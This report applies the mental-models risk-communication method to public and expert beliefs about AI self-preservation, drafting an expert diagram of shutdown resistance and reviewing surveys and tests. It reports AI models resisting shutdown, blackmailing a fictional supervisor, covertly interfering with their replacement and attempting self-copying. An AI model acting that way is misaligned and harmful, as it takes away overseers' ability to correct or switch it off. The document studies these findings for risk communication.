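# Comparing Public and Expert Beliefs About AI Self-Preservation

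## Mental models and the question of AI self-preservation

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do. For example, some people think of a thermostat as a kind of tap, so that a higher setting makes the heat arrive faster. This model is wrong, and people who act on it usually end up with a room that is too hot. Mental models consist largely of beliefs about causes, and those beliefs can influence what people want done about a problem. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cites research on climate change in which people's beliefs about the cause predicted the policy they preferred.

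The mental-models approach comes from risk communication, the study of how to give people the information they need to decide about possible harms. Researchers set out how specialists think a risk works, find out how lay people think it works, and compare the two. They then write an explanation aimed at the differences that matter for decisions, and test it. The risk here is self-preservation by artificial intelligence, meaning behaviour by an AI system that keeps it running or unchanged. Specialists disagree about whether a system would act to stop people switching it off, copy itself to another computer, or pursue goals of its own, and about why it would do so. A lay belief that differs from one specialist's view may therefore match another's.

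### The five steps

M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental models approach in the 1990s, with its base in Carnegie Mellon University's Department of Engineering and Public Policy. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes what came before it. Risk managers first believed that they only had to get the numbers right, later gave people the numbers, and later still tried to explain them. Fischhoff observes that people sometimes just want to know how a risky process works, rather than to get a number, perhaps so that they can operate a piece of equipment or follow a public debate over a technology.

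Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set the method out at length in a 2002 book, *Risk Communication*. The scoping review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* condenses it to five steps:

1. Draw the expert model. Researchers read the literature and question specialists, then put what they learn into an influence diagram, a drawing of factors joined by arrows. An arrow means that one factor affects another.
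2. Hold open-ended interviews. People from the intended audience explain the hazard in their own words, and the researchers compare what they hear with the diagram.
3. Survey a larger sample. Interviews bring out which beliefs exist but give little idea of how common they are, so a structured questionnaire follows.
4. Draft a communication. The survey results help the writers choose which gaps and errors deserve the space.
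5. Test the draft on readers and revise it.

The process can be divided differently. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) also lists five steps, but they begin with asking the audience about its goals and don't include a survey. When interviewees mention a factor that the experts left out, researchers add it to the expert model, so corrections run in both directions. In a Kenyan food safety study, for instance, the experts had not known that consumers avoided disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant.

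### Radon in homes

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and rock. It can build up indoors, and breathing it raises the risk of lung cancer. *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) recounts that in 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower, and chemical waste and water pollution highest.

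The interviews suggested that people needed to learn how radon behaves and where it comes from, whereas the rankings alone might have suggested telling them how dangerous it is. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that people assumed radon in a house was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic materials at Superfund sites, the badly polluted places on the US government's clean-up list. Bostrom reports that some also believed exposure came mainly from industrial or mining waste, when for most people the main source is gas from the soil under the house. These are reasonable guesses for anyone whose idea of radioactive contamination comes from news about waste dumps. But half of any quantity of radon decays in just under four days, so the level in a house stays high only while more gas enters. Ventilation under the floor can lower the level.

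The belief mattered because householders must decide whether to test their homes and, if the reading is high, whether to pay for repairs. If they believe contamination is permanent, a test can bring only bad news and perhaps a lower sale price, so not testing is a fairly sensible choice, and a stronger warning does nothing to change it. Bostrom cautions that making a risk seem more severe without explaining how to control it may simply cause undue worry.

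So the useful message about radon covered the process as well as the danger: the gas comes up from the ground, a householder can measure it, and a contractor can fix the problem. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) compared three radon brochures, some of them developed with the new mental-models method. They randomly assigned undergraduates to the reading conditions and gave them, among other tasks, a 58-item true-false test covering common misconceptions and points from the expert model. Respondents could also answer "maybe true" or "don't know", which helps distinguish firm errors from guesses. Readers of the mental-models brochures knew more about radon afterward. But because they were students and most had no house to test, the experiment is weak evidence about what homeowners would do.

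A scoping review that searched the literature in February 2014 found more than 100 papers that used the mental models approach, but only 12 that went on to write a communication and test it. Eight of the 12 had a control condition, and five reported random assignment. All 12 found some benefit, most often in knowledge, but the review notes that the same researchers usually wrote both the message and the quiz, and that studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

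What people know is also an imperfect guide to what they do. In one trial in the review, teenage girls who watched an interactive video about sexually transmitted disease learned no more than girls who got a book or brochure, but the girls who got a book or brochure were twice as likely to be diagnosed with one afterwards. The video format itself may have made the difference. In an older study of nuclear power sources for spacecraft, people who read the mental-models brochure knew more than the comparison group but did not differ in attitude.

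AI self-preservation looks more like the spacecraft case than the household radon case. A householder can test for radon, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI company can change how the company trains or switches off its systems. Most people can still decide which rules and politicians to support, and how far to trust a product. *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications* (Mayer and Bruine de Bruin, 2014) adapts the method to public decisions of this sort about emerging technologies.

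### Language models, training and agents

Most of the current argument is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and continues it one fragment at a time, by calculating which fragment is likely to come next. It calculates this using its weights, a very large collection of numbers stored in files.

Training sets those numbers. First a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a huge body of human writing well. Further rounds of adjustment make some kinds of output more likely, such as answers that people rate highly or program code that passes its tests. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they have to test a finished model to find out what it does. For the same reason, two competent people can watch the same behaviour and disagree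 about its cause.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Software around the model carries out the commands in its output, such as opening a web page or running a program, feeds the results back to it as text, and repeats this until the task is done. This gives the system some autonomy, meaning that it can act and choose without step-by-step human direction. Tools also make self-preservation more consequential, because an agent with the right permissions can delete the file that was going to shut it down, whereas a chatbot without tools can only write about doing so.

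### What "self-preservation" can mean

Suppose an agent sorting a company's records finds a script that will switch it off at noon, disables the script, and carries on sorting. Researchers call this shutdown resistance, meaning self-preservation aimed at avoiding being switched off or replaced. Used this way, the term describes behaviour and leaves the cause open. The agent may have misread its instructions, or reproduced a pattern from the many stories about machines that refuse to die. An engineer can confirm from the logs that the agent disabled the script, even if the cause remains unknown.

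A stronger claim is that the agent disabled the script *because* the sorting was unfinished. Staying on would then matter only as a means of finishing the task, so the same agent should shut down at noon if given a job that goes better when it does. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, generalises this idea. Establishing why the agent disabled the script requires varying the task and checking whether the behaviour changes with it, since the logs of a single episode are not enough.

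A third claim is that the agent feels a wish to live, so that being shut down would be bad *for the agent* and the agent would mind. This requires sentience, the capacity to have good or bad experiences. It does not follow from either of the other claims, just as a chess program's protecting its king does not mean that the program minds checkmate.

People who say "AI will try to survive" could mean that a system would resist shutdown to finish a task, that it would imitate fiction, or that it would have a felt wish to live. These explanations call for different responses. If unfinished tasks are the cause, developers can change the instructions or the scoring so that an agent loses nothing by stopping. If the system is imitating fiction, they can look for the cause in its training text. If it has a felt wish to live, switching it off may harm it, a concern that the other explanations don't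 raise. A survey question that asks only whether AI will "want to preserve itself" doesn't distinguish between these beliefs.

### What self-copying involves

Self-copying means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another computer. Researchers also call it self-replication, a biological term that can make the process sound more like reproduction than it is. Copying the weights is easy to picture because they are files, which can be copied exactly, although those of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more. But the weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so the system also needs a second machine with enough memory and usually specialised chips, and a login or payment method to access it. It has to transfer the files across the network before anybody blocks it, then install the software that runs the model and start it. If the copy is to act as an agent,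 the system must also connect it to tools and give it a task.

Many AI agents that tried to copy themselves would fail at the first step because they couldn't get the model's weights. The model runs on its developer's servers, and the agent software only exchanges text with it, so neither has any ordinary way to read the weights. AI companies routinely run copies of the same model on many machines to serve their customers. People worry about self-copying because it could put an unauthorised copy on a machine that the developer cannot switch off. Even a successful copy would not show why the agent made it. The agent might have copied itself because a user told it to, or because a backup made the task more likely to succeed.

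### Partial studies of beliefs about AI

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies all five steps to AI self-preservation, whether under that name or as shutdown resistance or self-replication. A comparison of public and expert beliefs therefore has to draw on partial studies designed for other purposes.

Research on AI has used the mental models approach, but to address wrong answers rather than self-preservation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) draws on it to study warnings for people who ask language models health questions. Two of the paper's hypotheses come from the approach: that a warning should fit the question at hand, and that it should explain how the error arises.

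For the interview step, *Reflection of Its Creators* reports conversations with 25 members of the US public and 20 AI experts about AI in general. Ideas about humanness, the traits that people think set humans apart from other intelligent actors, were central in both groups. This suggests that lay people are not the only ones who reason about AI by comparing it with a person. In the much larger *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 scenarios. Like the radon rankings, though, such ratings can show that two groups differ without showing what either group thinks would cause the harm.

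*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the survey closest to the subject, asked AI experts, but not the public, whether drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems, and whether "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, 15% agreed that switching off is always possible, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about scalable oversight may have changed experts' minds, or those who were already worried may have been more likely to read about it. Either way, an expert model that included only "people can switch it off" or "people cannot" would misstate what many experts believe, so the diagram has to mark that link as disputed.

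## Drawing the expert model of why an AI system might resist shutdown

An expert model pools what many specialists know, so no single specialist has to believe all of it. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001) adds that experts know far more about a hazard than most people need, and that the decision the audience faces should determine what the model includes. For AI self-preservation, that decision is mostly about which rules to support and how much access to give an AI agent. The expert model therefore needs to include the causes that a rule or permission could change, and can leave out most of the engineering.

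Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, draw an arrow from one factor to another if knowing the first should change the prediction of the second, as knowing a patient's age changes the predicted odds of severe COVID-19. By that test, an arrow should run to "the agent disables the script" from "the agent can edit its own shutdown script", but probably not from "the agent has a friendly name".

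### Whom to ask, and how answers become arrows

A Dutch study of livestock farms and their neighbours' health shows how to draw an expert model when the evidence is patchy. For *Intensive Livestock Farming and Residential Health*, Eijrond, Claassen and colleagues (2019) read the literature and then interviewed 20 scientists, five each from public health, veterinary science and the social sciences, and five from other areas such as toxicology and engineering. The interviewer began with broad questions to avoid leading the scientists, then asked them to rank a list of hazards from the literature. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and a second independently sorted two of them as a check. The team then sent the draft diagram to all 20 interviewees and revised it from their comments. Dotted lines marked the health effects that remained uncertain.

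The scientists interviewed also disagreed about what "intensive livestock farming" meant. Most meant a lot of animals in a small area, but some meant farms without enough land to grow their own feed. AI experts would surely disagree about "self-preservation" and "goal" too, so an interviewer should ask what they mean by these words before asking whether they believe AI systems can have either. A reasonable panel would include people who train models, safety researchers, security engineers who manage agents' permissions, and some of the philosophers and cognitive scientists who doubt the whole argument for AI self-preservation.

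Turning conversations into a diagram also takes some method. In *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance*, Vonken, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) used a fixed template that ran from causes to consequences to actions. They listed the factors under each heading and worked out how they were linked. Three experts checked the draft and added to it. For instance, an infection-prevention specialist added patient factors, and another expert added the vaccination of hospital staff.

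Suppose an AI engineer tells an interviewer, "It killed the script because we'd told it to finish the job and it had admin rights." That sentence contains three factors: an instruction to finish, administrator rights, and an attempt to stop the shutdown. The coder draws an arrow from each of the first two to the third. If another engineer insists that the instruction made no difference, the coder keeps the arrow from the instruction but marks it as disputed.

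Some researchers review the literature instead of interviewing experts. *A qualitative study of the knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors of people* exposed to diesel exhaust at work took its expert beliefs from such a review. For AI this shortcut would be risky. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A considerable share of the papers defined AI beyond human control in terms of consciousness, sentience or other inner states. One author they cite expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The best-known argument for shutdown resistance doesn't require AI to have any such states. Much of the debate also takes place in blogs and books, which the review's two academic indexes don't cover, so a diagram drawn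 from indexed journals alone could put sentience at the center and miss the reasoning that most worries safety researchers.

### A draft diagram in words

The published arguments supply enough for a draft, although it still needs interviews and a check by reviewers. Take again the agent that is sorting a company's records when it finds a script that will switch it off at noon. The main chain runs like this:

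training → goal-directed behaviour → shutdown stands in the way of the task → attempt to avoid shutdown → the system stays on

In the diagram, capability and access are side inputs to the attempt, since the agent must be able to find and change the script. Safeguards are a side input to the outcome, since they determine whether an attempt works.

The arrow from training to goal-directed behaviour means that rewarding success teaches a system to steer toward results, even in situations its developers never covered. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) accepts something like this, and cites an experiment in which language models tuned to maximise a game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, defending an essay in a comment thread at Human Progress, disputes it for current systems. He points out that the same model may resist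 shutdown under one wording and comply under another, which looks more like local habits than a persistent objective. But an agent can pursue a task for an hour without having any goal that outlasts it, and in that hour it could remove a script set to shut it down at noon.

Whether shutdown is "in the way" depends on the task, but there is little reason to dispute that a noon shutdown interrupts a job that would take until three. Experts disagree about the next arrow, from "in the way" to an attempt to resist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (not the Ann Bostrom of the radon studies) accept it for very capable systems in general. Boudry rejects it as a general tendency, and other philosophers accept much weaker versions.

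Both sides accept the arrow from capability and access. Although sceptical, Boudry warns against giving erratic agents free access to a computer or a bank account. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expect optimal agents to stop people from deactivating them, but add the condition "if physically possible".

The arrow from safeguards to the outcome is also contested. An off switch outside the agent's reach, such as one that lets an operator cut power to the server, should easily stop the record-sorting agent. Experts who worry about more capable systems doubt that this will keep working. Penalties during training may also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if developers penalize power-seeking whenever they see it, while power-seeking still helps to get rewarded results, they could end up rewarding power-seeking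 that is harder to notice. That would add an arrow from the penalty back to what the system learns.

### Instrumental convergence, premise by premise

Omohundro made the original argument in 2008 by treating an AI system roughly as economists treat a rational agent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises the four drives he expected in any efficient goal-directed system: to become more efficient, to protect its goal from changes, to acquire resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives in. A system has a reason to avoid shutdown, for example, because being off would stop its progress on almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later expressed this as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

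Nick Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, according to which a system's intelligence and its final goals are largely independent. If both theses are right, a very intelligent machine would not automatically want sensible things, and even a machine with a dull goal would have a reason to stay on.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into steps:

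1. For a wide range of goals and situations, a system is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps itself running.
2. So systems with those goals are likely to try to keep themselves running.
3. Shutdown would stop them running, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Boudry's counterexample to the opening premise is a drone ordered to find its target and blow itself up. One reader replied that even this drone has to survive until it gets there. Both points hold, since the drone has a reason to stay on only until it arrives. A goal can therefore make survival useful for a while without creating a general drive to survive.

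*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more damaging objection from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. He finds that an agent whose basic desires are picked at random will lean toward preserving those desires and keeping more options open, but is no more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. This undercuts the idea that nearly any goal would lead an agent to protect itself. It is less reassuring about real systems, because developers train agents to complete tasks rather than giving them random goals, and an agent usually has to be on to complete a task.

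Even if survival would be useful to a system, the system may not pursue it. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) draws an analogy to robbing a bank. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, the record-sorting agent might give more weight to its operator's wishes than to finishing its task. Whether a system would pursue survival therefore depends on what else it values and how strongly, which nobody can determine from the training set-up alone.

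Defenders of the argument reply that training often instils the wrong values. In one of their examples, which Thorstad recounts, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple, and that no known case comes near the degree of error a catastrophe would require. That seems right about catastrophe, but a small error in an agent's values could still make it disable a shutdown script.

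Thorstad uses the same distinction to challenge the conclusion. To support a claim of existential risk, the conclusion has to hold in situations where the system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals a system might have. An agent could therefore resist shutdown over a batch of records but never when human survival was at stake. So the diagram should show "the system stays on" and "people suffer serious harm" as separate factors, with a disputed arrow between them.

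*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls a kernel of truth in instrumental convergence. But it concedes that in many situations no notion of power ranks an agent's options, and that in those cases the thesis doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Turner and colleagues asked whether the worry that an AI system might resist shutdown had a mathematical basis or came from treating machines like people. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing moves that earns the agent the most reward over time. Shutdown is typically a state the agent can enter but never leave.

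They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that an optimal agent collects from $s$ onward, $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions, so power is the ability to do well at many different goals. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent can't leave that state. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

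The main result concerns which action is best for "most" reward functions. In a toy version, shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose between two others. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and staying on is the best policy in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. When one branch contains a copy of everything available in another, then under fairly broad conditions at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make the larger branch the better choice as make the smaller one better.

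The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally in a finite world whose state it can fully observe, and it treats shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, so it describes what would be best for most reward functions, not what training is likely to produce. Turner and colleagues do not extend the result from optimal policies to learned ones, which they leave to future work. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) partly address this. They acknowledge that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and study decision procedures that are "retargetable", roughly meaning that a change of target can redirect what the procedure does. Many procedures have this property, and it can produce the same tendency without optimal choice.

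Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting the states open to it. Thorstad's example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Dreamland now has the most options, so by the same reasoning most agents should want to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy fix for shutdown resistance. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. This looks like a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the simpler argument that a noon shutdown would leave the records unsorted, which doesn't rely on counting states.

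In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad discusses at length a theorem by Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, that does not rely on counting. Thornley imagines an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain standard ways, that it plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. Such an agent will prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen while on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. The assumption about tampering is an obvious one to question, because developers might train an agent to object to tampering. Thorstad also gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Preferences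 can depend on whether someone has made a request, and a system with such preferences might want to keep working and still stop when told.

### Other routes to an attempt

An agent might also disable the noon script for reasons that have little to do with protecting a goal. Each of these reasons needs its own arrow into "attempt".

One possible source of shutdown resistance is the fiction in the training text, which a model may continue when a situation resembles it. Boudry gives this explanation for a well-known test in which a Claude model threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair to prevent a shutdown. On this reading, the model was continuing a story, and its behavior was coherent because the story was, not because it had a lasting plan. Readers in the thread replied that a model doesn't need a stable drive to be a problem, and that what matters for safety is when it will behave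 as if it wanted to stay on. One added that if a model can "care" about finishing a task at all, it is odd to call blocking a shutdown for the task's sake mere role-play.

The reply is correct about the consequences, because the script is disabled either way, but it does not explain where the behaviour came from. Boudry's main evidence, that small changes in wording greatly affect the behaviour, cannot settle that question either. Imitation would make the behaviour sensitive to wording, but so would a weak goal or a misunderstood instruction. A better test would hold the task fixed and vary how much the situation resembles a story about a rebellious machine.

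The explanation that models are confused by conflicting instructions has more direct support. An agent told both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown may not know which instruction takes priority. Thorstad describes an experiment in which several models kept working past a shutdown warning, and a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system with a strong drive to survive should have resisted when given that reason.

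However, in the original experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, one model, Grok 4, occasionally carried on even after being told that shutdown took priority over everything else. Ambiguity can explain much of the resistance, but perhaps not all of it. And an operator who needs to stop an agent in a hurry may not phrase the request carefully.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, objects that instrumental convergence assumes an unrealistic kind of rationality. The imagined machine plans brilliantly but pursues a single objective with no common sense about what people meant by it, and nothing about human intelligence suggests that planning and common sense can be separated so cleanly. Turner and colleagues list Mitchell among the critics who think the worry may come from anthropomorphism, the habit of treating machines as people. Thorstad offers a supporting example in which the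 language model GPT-4o, given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons.

Mitchell's objection has less force in the record-sorting case, which requires very little rationality. The agent only has to register that the script will end its task and that it can delete the script. Turner and Tadepalli also show that the argument does not require perfect optimisation. GPT-4o's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent will do halfway through a job, since a model can understand what people want without acting on it. The objection has more force against scenarios in which a system plots for years to take over the world in pursuit of one badly worded goal.

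### How many researchers accept which arrows

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closest to measuring support for individual arrows. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academic researchers and 16% worked in industry. Only 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came through the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Field used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements to agree or disagree with. The mental-models approach moves from interviews to a questionnaire in much the same way.

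Field describes two viewpoints. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AI systems to have drives toward self-preservation and control, and think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 78% of all respondents agreed that *technical* researchers should be concerned about such risks, so many people with some "tool" beliefs must have agreed too.

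The answers by profession are more useful for the diagram. The group columns show average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
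| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups give similar answers on whether self-preservation will emerge but very different answers on whether people can always turn the system off. This suggests that they disagree most about the arrow from safeguards to the outcome, although most of the philosophical literature is about earlier links. This is tentative because the safety researchers' averages come from about ten people at most.

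In the survey's detailed results, 21% of experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The abstract wrongly gives the 21%, the survey's best-known figure, as the share who had heard of the idea. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, some experts seem to have reached that view without knowing the standard argument for it. They may have been thinking of evolution, fiction, or their own experience with models, but their answers don't show which.

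Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and, as with scalable oversight, may only reflect who chooses to read the research. Field also had respondents read one of four short passages (three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI). Opinions barely moved, which doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity is the main obstacle, though people can learn only a little from one short passage.

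A much larger survey seems to show that researchers are less worried. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam reports that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

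But researchers may believe in a risk without naming it in a one-line answer about their greatest worry. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Someone could hold that view and still answer "fake news" because fake news is happening now. Karanam's result is good evidence that loss of control is not most researchers' main concern, but it doesn't show how many of them think an agent would disable a shutdown script, or why.

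### One diagram, two diagrams or only the common ground

With experts this divided, there are a few ways to draw the final model. The most cautious keeps only what nearly everyone accepts: an agent needs access before it can block a shutdown, it can do so without feeling anything, and an off switch beyond its reach makes success less likely. A communicator could defend each of these claims, but the model would leave out *why* a system might resist, which is the main thing people want to know.

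Separate diagrams for the tool view and the agent view would let each side present its whole case, but they would be a good choice only if experts really fell into two groups, and Field's evidence for that is fairly thin. Field linked two survey beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, so someone with one "tool" belief is only somewhat more likely to hold another. Field also does not count how many respondents fit either view. Boudry would fit neither diagram, because he doubts that models have goals but worries about giving them access.

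A single diagram with disputed links marked seems best. It can use dotted arrows, as Eijrond and colleagues did, if each is labeled with the reason it is dotted. The arrow from fiction to an attempt to resist shutdown is dotted because there is little evidence about that link. The arrow from "shutdown stands in the way" to an attempt is dotted because experts disagree about how widely the argument applies, which more data on today's models may not settle.

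Dotted arrows make it harder to judge interviewees' answers against the model. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* notes that the method assumes the expert model is more accurate than the public's, and here that assumption is safe only for the solid arrows. The researcher can record an error if an interviewee thinks a chatbot with no tools could delete its own shutdown script. But if one interviewee thinks an agent would resist to finish its job, and another thinks it would only be copying science fiction, the researcher should record which arrow each has in mind and mark neither wrong.

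## Checking the expert model against tests of AI systems

Interviewees will also talk about what AI systems have already done, and we can check those statements against test results. Someone who says "AI can already act to avoid being shut down" may mean that systems sometimes do so in tests, that they could copy themselves to another computer, or that they have done either in ordinary use, outside tests. The evidence is good for the claim about tests, mixed for copying, and almost absent for ordinary use.

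### Avoiding shutdown and replacement in tests

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for an AI agent acting against the people it works for. The test in which a Claude model threatened to expose a supervisor's affair comes from this study. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. Adding rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, made blackmail rarer but did not prevent it.

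Anthropic says, according to The Jerusalem Post, that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail anyone in these tests. This is fairly weak evidence about Haiku 4.5 itself, because Anthropic trained it and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why*. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had no such training. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models it covers, including Haiku 4.5, acted to protect both themselves and other models from shutdown. They protected themselves more when another model was present.

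Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research used a simpler set-up that didn't involve blackmail. They asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems and warned them partway that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

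Resistance depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

SurvAIval, from November 2026, covers far more situations. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models from six developers through 6,944 simulated conversations. In each, a simulated person gave an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down, pass its work to a replacement, accept retraining or report its own fault. The researchers used a language model to judge the agent's behaviour, and fixed rules to check from the log of its actions whether the step the person needed had happened.

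Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of the conversations. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all conversations, the needed step never happened. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The 26.4% figure includes decisions unrelated to shutdown and agents that protested but then complied, though these agents were a minority. It therefore should not be read as the chance that an AI agent will resist being switched off. Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power (69%), and their rate of resistance to shutdown was near the middle of the range. The main scenarios also combined every pressure that the researchers expected to encourage self-preservation, including permanent deletion and nobody checking afterwards.

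Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation at nearly the same rate but behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it in 61% of conversations, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had already delegated the decision, but they accept that deferring can be reasonable, and many operators would prefer it. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted covertly in 55% of its self-preservation cases, and in 46% it interfered directly with whatever was going to remove it.

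### Carrying out the steps of self-copying

Most evaluations of self-copying test the steps separately. RepliBench, a set of tasks built by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers steps such as obtaining computing power and getting a model running on it. The models work in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. A model that fails some of the steps probably can't copy itself unaided, but one that passes them all might still be unable to complete them in sequence. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the success rate on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

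*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), also from Palisade, tested the whole sequence. In earlier work, a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, had copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it access to the second machine. Air and colleagues made the agent gain that access itself. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy ran and answered requests.

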